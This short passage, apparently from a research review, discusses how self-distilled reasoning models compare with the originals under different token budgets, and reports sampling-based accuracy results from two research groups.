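Self-distillation can look helpful or harmful depending on the test. When Kaur and colleagues limited answers to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better. When the limit was 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the originals at best, because they stopped reasoning earlier. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues measured the chance of finding at least one correct answer in up to 128 samples. Self-distillation improved that chance at every number of samples, so those gains did not come from narrowing the model.
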